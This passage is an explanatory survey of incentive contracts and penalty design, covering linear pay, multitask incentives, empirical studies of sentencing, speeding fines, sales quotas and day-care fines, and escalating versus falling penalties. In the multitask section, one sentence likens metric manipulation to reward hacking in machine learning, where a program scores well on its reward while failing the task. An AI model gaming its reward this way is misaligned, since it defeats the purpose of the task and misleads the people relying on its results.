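Suppose the low, middle and high results in the first table are worth 0, 50 and 150 to the employer. The worker is now indifferent to risk, and trying hard costs her 10 in money. Hard work produces 90 on average and slacking produces 30. Paying her one sixth of what she produces makes trying hard just worthwhile and costs the employer 15 on average. A bonus of 25 for the high result alone also makes it just worthwhile, because trying hard raises her chance of the bonus from 10 to 50 percent, but it costs only 12.5 on average. The share costs more because it also pays for the middle result, which slackers reach just as often.

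With a full range of results and no other restriction, this reasoning leads to an extreme contract, in which the worker gets nothing below a threshold and the entire output above it. The employer would then lose everything if the result rose just above the threshold, and might sabotage the work to prevent that. Innes therefore also considered contracts under which the employer's income never falls as results improve. The best of these gives the worker only the excess over the threshold, similar to the option-like pay that Kadan and Swinkels found. In the example, she would keep only the amount above 125.

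### Why the best schedule can be a straight line

Mirrlees's penalty and Innes's threshold are both designed for a worker who chooses her effort once, but a salesperson can adjust hers as her total grows. Suppose she earns a bonus of 500 for reaching 10 sales in a month. On the last day, the next sale is worth 500 to her if she has made 9 and nothing if she has made 4 or 10. If she has made 4 or 10, she does better to delay the sale until the next month, and Holmström notes that this kind of gaming is common. A commission of 50 per sale gives her the same reason to sell every day.

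Holmström and Milgrom (1987) built a model around this idea in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*. In each period the worker makes one sale or none. She chooses her effort knowing everything that has happened, and the employer can base pay on the whole history. Her attitude to risk doesn't change as she gets richer, and effort costs her money, for example in lost earnings elsewhere. Yesterday's luck therefore doesn't affect what the employer should offer today, so the best bonus for a sale is the same in every period. Over the month, this adds up to a salary plus a fixed amount per sale.

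As the periods become very short, total sales follow the same bell curve as in Mirrlees's example. His penalty would work badly here, because a worker who can see her running total could slack whenever it was safely above the cutoff.

Holmström and Milgrom attribute linear pay partly to the worker's wide range of choices, which lets her exploit any complicated schedule. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, disagrees and attributes it to the assumption that the problem looks the same in every period. The exact assumptions about risk and noise may matter less, since Edmans and Gabaix obtain similarly simple contracts without them in a model where the worker sees each period's noise before acting.

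### How large should the share be?

With linear pay, the employer has only to choose a slope and a salary. Let the result be effort e plus noise that averages zero and has variance v. Pay is α times the result plus a salary β. Effort costs the worker c × e²/2, so the cost of one more unit of effort is c × e, and c is the slope at which that cost rises. A worker with risk aversion r values an uncertain income at its average minus r/2 times its variance. The variance of her pay is α²v, so the job is worth

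αe + β − ce²/2 − rα²v/2

to her. She increases her effort until the extra pay, α, equals the extra cost, c × e, which gives e = α/c.

The employer expects to keep (1 − α)e − β. The salary only moves money between the two of them, so the best share is the one that maximises their combined gain,

e − ce²/2 − rα²v/2 = α/c − α²/(2c) − rα²v/2.

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives 1/c − α/c − rαv = 0, and therefore

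α = 1 / (1 + r c v).

With r = 2 and c = 1, the worker should get half of the output if v is 0.5 and a fifth of it if v is 2. The combined gain is 0.25 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, compared with 0.5 if there were no noise. Offering a half share in the noisier job would turn the gain of 0.1 into a loss of 0.125, because the worker would produce 0.5 but her effort would cost 0.125 and the risk another 0.5.

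A high c also reduces the share, because effort then responds little to pay. Doubling the share always doubles effort in this model and quadruples the cost of the risk, but if c is 10, effort might rise only from 0.02 to 0.04.

### Options the employer doesn't know about

To use this formula, the employer must know how much the worker dislikes effort and how noisy the results are. Carroll instead considers an employer who knows some of the things a worker can do, suspects that there are others, and judges each contract by its worst case. In this model, both sides are indifferent to risk, and pay can't fall below zero.

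With the bonus of 25 for a high result, a worker who tries hard nets 2.5 on average, and the employer keeps 77.5. If she discovers a gamble that takes no effort and has a 12 percent chance of the high result, but otherwise produces nothing, she will take it because it pays her 3 on average. The employer's average income then falls to 15.

With a one-third share, she nets 20 from hard work and would get only 6 from the gamble, so she keeps working. She would switch only to something worth at least 20 to her. Since the employer receives twice her pay, it gets at least 40 on average, whatever options she finds.

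Carroll proves that no contract guarantees the employer more than the best linear one. The employer knows only that the worker can secure a certain amount for herself, and keeping their incomes in a fixed proportion turns that amount into the highest possible minimum for the employer. When one known action determines the guarantee, as hard work does here, the worker's best share is the square root of the ratio of that action's cost to its average output, which is √(10/90) = 1/3.

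If the worker has no hidden options, this protection reduces what the employer keeps from 77.5 under the bonus to 60 under the one-third share. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) reports that the worst-case shortfall of linear contracts, compared with the best contract for a fully known situation, grows in proportion to the number of actions. Carroll warns that his result doesn't justify the common practice of assuming full knowledge but considering only linear contracts, because the best share in the worst case generally differs from the best share in a known situation. If the worker might be able to steal all the output, no contract guarantees the employer anything.

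A related finding applies when the employer has the kind of ignorance that undermines Mirrlees's penalty. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) describes a version in which the employer knows the average result of each action but not how results vary around it. Suppose results lie between 0 and 100. In the worst case they might be all or nothing, so that effort with an average result of 60 produces 100 in 60 percent of cases and 0 in the rest. Only the pay at 0 and at 100 then matters, so a straight line between those two points does as well as the original schedule. Expected pay along the line depends only on the average result, so the line does equally well however results vary around that average. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) extends the finding to workers with several tasks.

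*Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) finds that the employer can improve on Carroll's guarantee by drawing the worker's share at random and telling her the outcome before she acts. The improvement can be arbitrarily large. The result requires her hidden options to be the same whichever share is drawn, which is plausible if they come from technology but less so if she can look for new ones after seeing the contract. Every contract she might receive is still linear, so the finding weakens the case for a single fixed share but not for linear pay.

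### When some of the work goes unmeasured

A pay schedule that suits a job with one task can do harm in a job with two. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) study this problem with their linear model, mainly for workers whose cost of effort depends only on their total effort across all tasks.

Suppose a teacher is happy to work six hours a day for a fixed salary, after which h extra hours cost her h²/2. Tests measure some of what she teaches, and nobody measures the rest, such as social skills. The value of her day is the hours she spends on tested material times the hours she spends on everything else. On a fixed salary, she doesn't mind how she divides her time, so she follows the school's wishes and spends three hours on each, for a value of 9. If the school pays her 2 for each hour's worth of improvement in test results, she works eight hours, all on tested material, and the value falls to 0.

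A smaller bonus doesn't solve the problem, because even 0.1 per hour is enough to make spending all her time on tested material her better option. Grading the test results more finely doesn't solve it either, because it only rewards the same shift more reliably. In practice, a teacher who cares about her pupils or tires of drilling them would shift only part of her time, but the bonus would still push her toward tested material.

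If the school finds a rough measure of the other skills, it must pay the same rate for both kinds of work, or the teacher will abandon the one that pays less. Suppose each hour is worth 1 as long as she splits her time evenly, tests are perfectly accurate, and the other measure has a variance of 2. With r = 2 and c = 1, the earlier formula gives a rate of 0.2 for both. The rate would be 1 if only test results mattered, so the poor measure of one task limits how strongly the school can reward the other.

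Weak incentives are therefore better when a valuable part of the job is hard to measure and competes with the rest for the worker's time. If the tasks don't compete, the employer can set the bonus rate for each task separately. The case for a fixed wage also depends on people being willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

Strong incentives can also lead people to manipulate the measure. Holmström cites Wells Fargo, where branch managers under pressure to meet sales goals opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. The bank earned about $2.6 million from the accounts and paid $185 million in penalties. After test-based incentives were introduced in Atlanta, investigators found cheating at 44 of 56 schools. A similar problem in machine learning is reward hacking, in which a program scores well on the reward while failing at the task. These scandals show that people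 will cheat for a measured reward, but not how much time honest teachers take away from unmeasured work.

An employer can sometimes avoid the conflict by giving one employee the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another employee the rest, with weak ones. An employer can also restrict what people do with their time instead of paying them more for results. In the American electronics industry of the 1980s, Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein found that independent sales agents worked entirely on commission and could represent other manufacturers, while sales employees received fixed wages and could not. Firms were more likely to use employees where performance was hard to evaluate and where work other than selling mattered more. The multitask theory predicts this pattern, but Holmström and Milgrom developed the relevant version of their model in 1994 to explain these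 findings, so the match isn't an independent test.

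## How do people respond to the slopes and steps of real schedules?

The models of penalties and pay assume that people notice how the consequence changes when they do a little more or a little less. Economists have looked for evidence of this in prison sentences, speeding tickets, sales records and pick-up times at Israeli day-care centres. They have studied how people respond both to how steeply the consequence rises and to steps in it.

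### Prison sentences and the severity of crimes

Crino and colleagues tested Mookherjee and Png's model on a 2004 survey of people in American prisons. They ranked each inmate's crime from 1 to 43 using the federal sentencing guidelines, which put attempted trespassing at 1, unarmed robbery at 21 and first-degree murder at 43. Their 2017 working paper covers 7,963 inmates, and the 2019 published version covers 8,071.

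In the average state, sentences were about 2.1 percent longer for each extra level of crime severity. Compounded over the whole scale, that would make the longest sentence only about 2.4 times the shortest, yet the average sentence for first-degree murder was 30 times the average for attempted trespassing. The thirtyfold gap compares raw averages at the two ends of the scale, while the 2.1 percent is an average of 40 state slopes, which adjust for weapons, drugs and earlier time in jail and depend mostly on crimes in the middle of the scale. Oregon's slope was 23 times Minnesota's. Both figures leave out the most severe punishments, life imprisonment and death, because those sentences have no length in days.

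As the model predicts, sentences for similar crimes were longer in states where a death penalty law raised the maximum penalty. The difference was 20 to 30 percent in the working paper, and the most cautious estimate in the published version is 19 percent, or about 2.4 extra years for the average inmate. Sentences were also longer where lower police wages made catching people less expensive.

These results fit the model, but they describe legislatures and courts. They suggest that states write roughly the schedules Mookherjee and Png would recommend, which could be true even if no offender knew the schedules. The results might also arise because voters who favour harsh punishment want both the death penalty and long sentences. To address this, Crino and colleagues compared each state with itself over time. The estimated effect of the death penalty grew but became much less precise, because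 few states changed their laws. Growing support for harsh punishment within a state could still explain both changes, and Crino and colleagues say that the relations between parts of an enforcement system have no causal interpretation.

Crino and colleagues tested whether offenders respond, but only in the working paper. Among the half of states with the steepest schedules, a slope one standard deviation steeper was associated with an 8.6 percent lower average offence level. They found no significant relationship in the other half. Each half had only about twenty states, and the test has other problems. It measures the crimes of prisoners, so a state that imprisons many petty offenders will have a low average severity regardless of how offenders respond to the schedule. A state with little serious crime may also find it easier to imprison its few serious offenders for a long time, in which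 case the mild crime would explain the steep schedule. However, steep schedules also keep serious offenders in prison longer, so a survey taken on a single date should find more of them, which would bias the test against finding lower severity.

The published version leaves this test out and says that it does not investigate what determines crime. It does report that states with high crime rates in the late 1990s later became harsher on the worst crimes and more lenient on the mildest, and that their crime rates fell further than those of other states. This comparison is only suggestive, because unusually high crime rates tend to fall anyway.

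### California's three-strikes law

A change in the law gives a better chance to see how offenders respond. California's 1994 three-strikes law doubled the sentence for a new felony if the offender had one earlier conviction for a serious or violent felony. With two such convictions, any new felony brought at least 25 years to life. Suppose a theft normally brings two years and a robbery five. On a second strike they bring four and ten, so the gap grows from three years to six. On a third strike both bring 25 years to life, so the gap disappears. Sentences still differ for crimes so serious that three times the normal sentence exceeds 25 years. Stigler warned about this kind of flat schedule, and Iyengar (2008) looked for its effects in *I'd rather be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*.

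Iyengar used records of people arrested in Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego between 1990 and 1999 to compare offenders who had committed the same earlier crimes in a different order. For example, one man might commit a theft and then a burglary, while another commits the same types of crime in reverse order. Burglary is one of the offences that trigger the law, and on Iyengar's reading every felony after it counts as a strike. The next felony would therefore be a second strike for the first man and a third for the other. If the difference between such offenders was constant before 1994, any later change in it should be due to the law.

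She estimated that the law reduced the share of third-strike offenders who committed another crime within two years by 14 percentage points, or 28 percent. For second-strike offenders the drop was 9 points. But among the third-strike offenders who did reoffend, the share whose new crime was violent rose by 9 to 10 points. Robbery and rape became more common relative to burglary and theft.

One explanation is that some burglars became robbers, since the penalty was now the same. Another is that the law deterred mainly non-violent offenders. Reoffending fell by 14 percentage points, or 28 percent, which implies that half the group would otherwise have reoffended. In a group of 100, if 15 of those 50 reoffenders would have been violent, and the law deterred 14 of the non-violent ones and no violent ones, 15 of the remaining 36 would be violent. The violent share would rise from 30 to 42 percent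 without anyone becoming more violent.

Iyengar concedes that she can't fully separate the two explanations. To support the first, she points out that the rise was concentrated in robbery, which resembles burglary apart from the use of force, and that more of the rape charges came with a charge of burglary or theft. But the violent share also rose by about 4 points among second-strike offenders, for whom the gap in years between mild and severe crimes had widened. She suggests that extra years matter less to people who already face many, but the law would produce the same pattern if it deterred non-violent offenders more.

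A more basic problem is that the comparison doesn't hold criminal history constant, as it was supposed to. California's Penal Code counts an earlier conviction as a strike only if that felony was itself serious or violent. An ordinary theft doesn't qualify, whether it came before or after the burglary, so the two men in the example face the same penalty for their next crime. Iyengar reports that sentences in her third-strike group did rise sharply after 1994, so many people in it probably had two qualifying convictions. This difference in criminal history makes her estimates much weaker evidence than they first appear.

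Taken at face value, her results imply that the law reduced violent crime overall. She calculates that it prevented about 74,000 violent crimes a year by discouraging people from offending at all, and added 21,000 through the shift to more serious crimes.

Other researchers disagree about almost every part of this. Iyengar reports that Helland and Tabarrok found in 2007 that the law did deter second-strike offenders, mainly violent ones, which contradicts the deterrence explanation for her results. Parker, in *Why California's 'Three Strikes' Fails as Crime and Economic Policy*, fitted a statistical model to five decades of California data and found no effect on violent crime, though with only one state and one change of law, it is hard to separate the law's effect from everything else that happened in 1994. Marvell and Moody (2001), in *Lethal effects of three strikes*, compared states and,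 in Iyengar's summary, found little change in overall crime but a significant increase in murders. Iyengar found fewer murders among the strike-eligible offenders who committed new crimes, and explained this by the death penalty, which still made the punishment for murder harsher than the punishment for robbery.

In *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, Roodman (2020) reviewed about three dozen studies of this kind and could obtain or reconstruct the data and code for eight. He found significant methodological problems in seven of the eight, and four needed major reinterpretation. The three-strikes evidence is therefore compatible with Stigler's warning but doesn't establish it.

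### Steps on the road

A step allows a sharper test than a slope, because people on either side of it are nearly alike. It can also make people cluster just below it, which economists call bunching. For most of the 2010s, the fine for speeding outside German towns was 30 euros at 20 km/h over the limit and 70 euros at 21 over. Where the limit is 120, driving 100 kilometres at 141 km/h instead of 140 saves about 18 seconds. If drivers knew the fines and could hold a speed exactly, hardly anyone would choose to be 21 over, and drivers would cluster at 20 over, leaving a gap just above.

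In *Bunching on the Autobahn?* (2018), Traxler, Westermaier and Wohlschlegel tested whether drivers bunch just below the speeds at which the penalty jumps. They used more than 150,000 speeding tickets and, because tickets cover only drivers fast enough to get one, 290,000 measurements from a traffic monitoring system. They found only modest bunching, even though their survey suggested that German drivers know the steps well.

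Knowing the table of fines isn't enough to aim at a step. Speedometers usually read slightly high, and the police subtract a tolerance before they look up the fine, so the fine rises at a different speedometer reading from the speed in the table. Traffic also makes speeds vary. Fines can have a strong effect even when bunching is modest. Someone who would drive 40 km/h over the limit without fines, but drives 12 over because of them, has responded strongly without adding to the cluster at 20.

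Drunk drivers have even less control over which side of a step they land on. Hansen (2015), in *Punishment and Deterrence*, studied breath tests in the state of Washington, where the minimum fines, jail terms and licence suspensions increase at a blood-alcohol level of 0.08 percent and again at 0.15. He found no bunching below either step, so drivers just above and just below one can usefully be compared. A driver who tests at 0.081 is much like one who tests at 0.079, except for the punishment.

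Drivers just above 0.08 were up to 2 percentage points less likely to commit another drunk-driving offence in the following years, a fall of 17 percent from a rate of about 12 percent. Crossing 0.15 reduced the rate by about another percentage point, or 9 percent. Heavier punishment therefore seems to affect what people do later. But Hansen could count only offences that the police recorded. Several penalties also change at each step, so it's hard to say which of them works. Drivers above a step may drive less because they have lost their licence, or may have learned that the next conviction will bring a heavier penalty. The results also apply only to people whom the police have already stopped, so they don't show how many others drink less because of the 0.08 limit.

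### Quotas and accelerating commissions

A salesperson knows where the step is and can often choose which side of it a sale falls on. Holmström's point about salespeople who hold back orders after meeting a quota suggests that sales should bunch in time.

In *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts* (1998), Oyer looked for the effects of sales quotas and executive bonuses in the accounts of American manufacturers. Many of these incentives run over a company's fiscal year. Companies end that year in different months, so he could separate its effect from ordinary seasons such as Christmas. He found that sales were higher at the end of the fiscal year and lower at the start than in the middle, as you would expect if people rush to close deals before the deadline and have fewer left afterwards. But he couldn't observe the contracts, and managers who want the annual report to look good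 might push sales at the same time of year even if nobody had a quota.

Larkin had much more detailed data for *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (2014), which examines one large software vendor. Its commission rate rose as a salesperson sold more within a quarter, and the count reset each quarter. This can tempt salespeople to discount a deal to close it sooner. Suppose, using invented rates, that the commission is 5 percent on the first million of sales and 15 percent on the rest. A saleswoman who has already sold a million is negotiating a deal worth 200,000. If it closes now she earns 30,000, and if it closes early next quarter she earns 10,000. She can offer the customer a 10 percent discount to sign this week and still earn 27,000, which is 17,000 more than if she waits. The discount costs the company 20,000.

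Larkin found that salespeople did time their deals this way and agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when closing helped their commission. He put the cost to the vendor at 6 to 8 percent of revenue. That figure covers only the mispricing, so the scheme could still have been worthwhile if the steep commission also made people work harder or kept the best of them from leaving. The data also come from a single company, so they don't show how common the problem is.

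Steenburgh (2008), in *Effort or timing*, however, studied individual sales records at another company, which paid lump-sum bonuses for meeting quotas, and concluded that the bonuses mainly made people work harder. In all three studies, people seem to have known where the steps were. How much the employer loses depends on how easily employees can move a sale between periods and whether they can change the price to do it.

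### When a small fine or payment backfires

In each of these cases, people at least responded in the direction of the incentive. Gneezy and Rustichini reported the best-known exception in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). They recorded how many parents collected their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa over 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, under three US dollars, for arriving more than ten minutes late. Lateness at those centres rose over the next few weeks and settled at almost twice its earlier level. It stayed about as high after the centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week. There was no such change at the other four centres.

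As the title "A Fine Is a Price" suggests, parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned the teacher's extra time into a service they could buy. In the basic model, the fine T(a) has changed b(a), the parent's own net benefit from being late. Suppose a parent gains 20 from being late but feels guilt worth 25. Without a fine, the parent comes on time. A fine of 10 that removes the guilt leaves a net gain of 10, so the parent comes late, and only a fine above 20 would get the parent to come on time again. If the guilt doesn't return once the fine is gone, the parent keeps coming late.

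Gneezy and Rustichini offered another explanation, which doesn't depend on anyone's feelings changing. The contract with parents didn't specify what would happen if they were late. A cautious parent might have feared that the owner would eventually refuse to keep the child. Parents learned from the small fine that the owner's response to lateness was mild, and they still knew this after the owner dropped the fine. If this explanation is right, a fine combined with a credible threat of something worse might not have backfired.

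The study can't distinguish between the two. It was also small, covering ten centres in one city, and the researchers followed them for only four weeks after the fine ended. No centre tried a large fine, so the results don't show that fines in general increase the behaviour they punish. By contrast, Haselhuhn and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Personal Experience on Behavior*, found that video rental customers who had paid a late fee were more likely to return their next films on time. But rental shops already charge for everything, so their customers may have felt little guilt about lateness even before they paid a fee.

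Gneezy and Rustichini found a similar drop with rewards in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000). They paid 160 students, split into four groups, a fixed 60 shekels each to answer 50 IQ-style questions, and offered three of the groups an extra payment for each correct answer.

| Extra pay per correct answer, in shekels | Average correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 28.4 |
| 0.1 | 23.1 |
| 1 | 34.7 |
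| 3 | 34.1 |

In the first experiment, the smallest payment reduced performance by about a fifth, and larger payments raised it above the unpaid level. In the second, pairs of high-school students went from door to door collecting for charity. Unpaid pairs collected about 239 shekels on average. Pairs who received 1 percent of the total from the researchers, typically about a shekel and a half, collected 154, and pairs who received 10 percent collected 219. In both experiments, a small payment lowered performance compared with no payment, and a larger one reversed some or all of the drop.

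A much larger experiment did not find that tiny payments put people off. In *What Motivates Effort?*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked nearly 10,000 online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes under one of many incentive schemes. Workers with no extra pay scored 1,521 points on average. Workers who received one cent per 1,000 points, or about two cents each, scored 1,883. The average rose to 2,029 at one cent per 100 points and 2,175 at ten cents per 100 points, so more than half of the total gain came with the smallest payment.

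The two sets of results may both be right. People who press keys for an online employer have little reason to try except the money. Students who collect for charity also want to help, and a small payment might weaken that motive. The payment needed to make up for that loss would then depend on how much people cared beforehand, which an employer or a day-care owner seldom knows. But Gneezy and Rustichini had only 40 students in each group of the test experiment and 30 pairs in each group of the charity one, so the size of the drop is uncertain even in settings like theirs.

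### Do people know the schedule they face?

Salespeople come closest to the agent in the models. Their contract states the schedule, they know their running total, and a single deal can be worth thousands. German drivers also know their schedule but can't adjust their behavior to it precisely. There is little evidence on whether criminals know theirs. Marvell and Moody warned that offenders might not be aware of three-strikes laws, but Iyengar found signs that they were. After 1994, arrested people with no strikes yet became 8 percentage points less likely to commit one of the offences that trigger the law. Offenders with strikes who committed new crimes became more likely to commit them outside California, most often in Nevada or Arizona. The increase was 6 percentage points for a second strike and 8.5 for a third. Moving a crime across a state border to avoid a sentence requires some knowledge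 of the laws on both sides. However, the finding about out-of-state crimes depends on the same doubtful classification of strikes as her main results.

People can also respond to a penalty without learning anything new about the schedule. In the video-rental data, Haselhuhn and colleagues separated the effect of paying a fine from the effect of learning about it. Paying a fine made customers more punctual afterward, and a large fine did more than a small one, but the effect faded quickly. A similar effect may explain some of what Hansen found among drunk drivers. A driver who has just spent time in jail may avoid drinking before driving for a while without learning that the penalty jumps at 0.15.

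The studies suggest that people track a schedule closely when it is written down, applies to them often and depends on something they can control. Where punishment is rare and the rules are complicated, they probably respond to a rough idea of how severe it is and to their own experience of it. Fine gradations in a prison code may therefore have little effect on which crime offenders choose, even if they notice a change as large as 25 years to life.

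## Should the penalty rise each time someone reoffends?

Suppose a factory's illegal dumping does 100 of harm each time, and the expected fine is also 100. The factory then dumps only when dumping saves it more than 100, whether it is the first time or the fifth. This reasoning gives the state no reason to look up the factory's record. On this view, a repeated crime is no different from a repeated purchase, as Miceli (2012) puts it in *Escalating Interest in Escalating Penalties*. Yet courts, regulators and sports leagues routinely punish repeat offenders more harshly.

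A defence of rising penalties has to explain why the first one should be mild. Saying that some acts, such as assault, should never happen doesn't help much, because the state could set the first penalty high enough to deter everyone who can be deterred, and none of them would reach a second offence. Long prison terms keep repeat offenders off the streets, but that can't explain rising fines.

### What a record reveals

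One explanation, which Miceli credits to Polinsky and Rubinfeld (1991), is that some people are more inclined to offend than others, and a record helps to identify them. Suppose the police catch a reckless driver speeding in one year out of two, on average, and any other driver in one year out of twenty. If 10 percent of drivers are reckless, they make up 53 percent of the drivers caught in a given year and 92 percent of those caught two years in a row.

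This information is useful only if reckless drivers need a different fine. They may need one if part of what they gain from speeding is a thrill that society doesn't want to count as a benefit. A fine equal to the harm would then leave them speeding too often. Raising the fine only for repeat offenders would affect mostly reckless drivers, while raising it for everyone would also deter people with a good reason to hurry.

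A first offence also shows how much the offender gains. Someone who offends despite an expected fine of 40 probably gains more than 40, so the same fine is unlikely to stop them next time. Buehler and Eschenbaum (2020), in *Explaining escalating prices and fines*, analyse this alongside the pricing problem of a monopolist, who can also learn from a customer's past purchases. They find that rising fines are optimal if the authority can't commit to a schedule in advance and gives offenders' gains less than full weight.

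Miceli's 2012 model assumes that the authority doesn't know how much offenders gain, that punishment is costly, and that some people will offend whatever the penalty. A mild first penalty avoids the expense of punishing those people harshly, and a harsher second one deters the rest.

In a simplified version, 100 people can each offend once a year for two years, and each offence does 10 of harm. A penalty of 20 would stop 40 of them, and nothing would stop the other 60. Each penalty also costs the state 20 to impose. A year with no penalty therefore costs society 100 × 10 = 1,000, and a year with the penalty costs 60 × (10 + 20) = 1,800. Imposing the penalty only in the second year costs 2,800 in total, which is less than the 3,600 it costs to impose it in both years and deter the 40 from the start.

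But never punishing anyone costs only 2,000. Miceli rules this option out as uninteresting because it deters nobody. If it is allowed, rising penalties are never the cheapest choice in his model, because their cost is always halfway between those of the other two policies. If 80 of the 100 people could be deterred, a year with the penalty would cost 600, and deterring them from the start would be cheapest. The model therefore supports rising penalties only for a society that insists on punishing repeat offenders even when this costs more than the crimes it prevents. Miceli ends by saying that purely economic models leave out an important reason why such penalties are so common, which is that they "feel right".

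### Mistakes and ignorance

Stigler suggested that some first offences are accidents, which is a better argument for a mild first penalty. Suppose a careful restaurant breaks a hygiene rule by accident in one year out of ten, a careless one breaks it every year, and inspectors notice every breach. With a fine of 100 per breach, the careful restaurant expects to pay 20 over two years and the careless one 200. If the first breach brings only a warning and the second a fine of 200, the careless restaurant still pays 200, but the careful one expects to pay only 2.

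Reserving the penalty for a second breach within two years resembles Mirrlees's rare, harsh penalty for workers. Two breaches in that time are much stronger evidence of carelessness than one, so the penalty seldom falls on careful people. It also protects people from being punished for a single mistake by an inspector. The drawback is that anyone can break the rule once without penalty.

*Expressive Law and Escalating Penalties* (Miceli, 2023) weighs this drawback against the benefits when first offences result from ignorance of the law. In the model, some people don't know that an act is illegal, and once convicted they never do it again, whatever the penalty. The rest know the law and break it whenever they expect to gain more than they lose. Everyone can offend in each of two periods. Let α be the share of people who don't know the law, h the harm from an offence, b what a calculating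 offender gains from it, and c the cost to society of each unit of punishment.

If every offence carries a penalty of b, calculating people never offend. The others each offend once and receive a punishment they didn't need, so the cost per head is α(h + cb). If a first conviction carries no penalty and a second carries b, everyone offends exactly once, and the cost per head is h. Rising penalties are therefore better when

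α > h / (h + cb).

With h = 50, b = 30 and c = 1, more than 62.5 percent of people must be unaware of the law. If punishment costs society twice as much (c = 2), the threshold falls to about 45 percent. The threshold stays the same when the police catch only some offenders.

Such high shares are plausible for an obscure filing requirement or a new fishing rule, but hardly for burglary. Since courts punish repeat burglars more harshly too, ignorance can explain only some of the rising penalties in use.

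### When the first offence should cost the most

Several economists have found that penalties should fall when someone reoffends. Miceli cites Burnovski and Safra (1994) and two papers by Winand Emons (2003 and 2004). In Emons's model, the offence is always undesirable, a person can commit it at most twice, and fines can't exceed the person's wealth. The state wants to prevent every offence with as little policing as possible.

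Suppose a person has 1,000 and would gain 100 from each crime. The state can divide the 1,000 in any way between the fines for a first and a second conviction. The table shows how likely capture must be for the person to commit neither crime.

| Fine for first conviction | Fine for second conviction | Chance of capture needed |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 750 | 40% |
| 500 | 500 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 11.1% |

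Nobody can be convicted a second time without a first conviction, so money reserved for the second fine deters less than the same money added to the first. If the whole 1,000 is charged on the first conviction, a 10 percent chance of capture would be enough to deter a single crime. But a person who has lost everything has nothing left to pay a second fine, so the chance must be slightly higher for the first fine to outweigh the gain from the second crime too.

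The policy works only as long as nobody offends, because anyone who offends by accident, out of ignorance or for an unusually large gain has nothing left to lose afterwards. Emons's 2007 paper assumes that law-abiding people sometimes break the law by accident, and under that assumption rising penalties can be optimal.

Polinsky and Shavell's 1998 model, which counts offenders' gains as a benefit to society, gives a result between the two. In the second of its two periods, first-time offenders pay a smaller fine than repeat offenders. But a person who offends in both periods pays the maximum each time, so no individual's fine rises.

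Some experimental evidence supports falling fines. In *Penalty Structures and Deterrence in a Two-Stage Model*, Anderson, DeAngelo, Emons and colleagues tested a model that predicts falling fines deter more than rising ones, and found that falling fines did reduce risky behaviour more. The result is evidence about how people respond to a schedule of fines, but it doesn't establish how many real first offences are accidents, on which much of the case for rising penalties depends.

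The legal penalty may also need to change with a person's record to keep the overall deterrent constant. The police often look first at people they already know, and Dana (2001) treats this as an argument for falling penalties in *Rethinking the Puzzle of Escalating Penalties for Repeat Offenders*. If an offence does 100 of harm and the chance of capture rises from 10 to 25 percent after a conviction, the fine needed to make the expected penalty equal the harm falls from 1,000 to 400. But offenders also learn from experience, and if practice reduces their chance of capture to 5 percent, the fine should rise to 2,000.

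Stigma is one reason to raise the fine for repeat offences. A first conviction may end someone's career, but a second does little further damage because their reputation is already lost. If the lost prospects are equivalent to a fine of 60 after the first conviction and only 10 after the second, a total penalty of 100 requires a fine of 40 the first time and 90 the second.

### Sharing a pasture

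In all these models a state sets the penalties, but people who share a resource often set their own. With common-pool resources, such as fisheries, pastures and irrigation channels, it is hard to keep anyone out and whatever one person takes is no longer there for the others, so each user is tempted to take too much. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed such resources for a long time, and in 1990 she listed eight design principles that these communities tended to share, the fifth of which was graduated sanctions.

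Game theorists had shown that users could keep each other in check by threatening permanent retaliation. Under this rule, known as *grim trigger*, everyone holds back until somebody takes too much, and from then on everyone takes as much as they can. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) illustrates a different rule, based on each offender's record, with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if neither defects than if both do.

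Harré's numbers are years in jail, but they can also stand for the losses of two herders who share a pasture. Each loses 1 per season if both limit their herds, and 2 if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, he loses nothing and his neighbour loses 3. Overgrazing therefore saves a herder 1, whatever the neighbour does.

Now let k be the number of times a herder has overgrazed before, and add a penalty of λ × k each time he does it again. Overgrazing stops paying when

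λ × k > 1.

With λ = 0.4, the penalty is 0 for the first breach, 0.4 for the second and 0.8 for the third, so all three are worthwhile. The fourth would bring a penalty of 1.2, so a herder with k = 3 stops. By then he has gained 1 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.8. If his neighbour held back throughout, the neighbour lost 6 from those three breaches.

Harré expects agents who look ahead to avoid even the lightly punished early breaches. In this simple game they have no reason to, because each of the three breaches is profitable whenever it happens. A herder would want to keep a clean record if he expected a drought in which overgrazing would save him much more than 1, or if he feared a false accusation.

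Permanent retaliation prevents even the first breach if the herders care enough about the future. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (Li, Liu and Tu, 2026) gives the general condition. Here it requires a discount factor of at least one half, because a herder who overgrazes saves 1 this season and loses an extra 1 in every later season.

The rules differ most when somebody makes a mistake. Suppose the herders have a discount factor of 0.9, and one of them sees a bare patch of grass and wrongly concludes that the other has overgrazed. The table compares permanent retaliation and the rising penalty with a fixed penalty of 1.2 per breach.

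| Rule | Profitable breaches | Cost of a first false accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent retaliation | None | 10 for each herder |
| Fixed penalty of 1.2 | None | 1.2 for the accused |
| Rising penalty, λ = 0.4 | Three | Nothing at once, but 0.4 more for each later accusation |

Under permanent retaliation, each herder loses an extra 1 every season from then on, a loss worth 10. If such a mistake happens in one season out of twenty, cooperation has only a 36 percent chance of lasting twenty seasons.

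Li and colleagues studied graduated sanctions because of this fragility, since such sanctions let people correct mistakes and keep cooperating. But cooperation also survives a mistake under the fixed penalty, so most of the protection comes from limiting the punishment, not from making it rise. The rising penalty punishes a first mistake more lightly, but it also lets an offender profit from three breaches.

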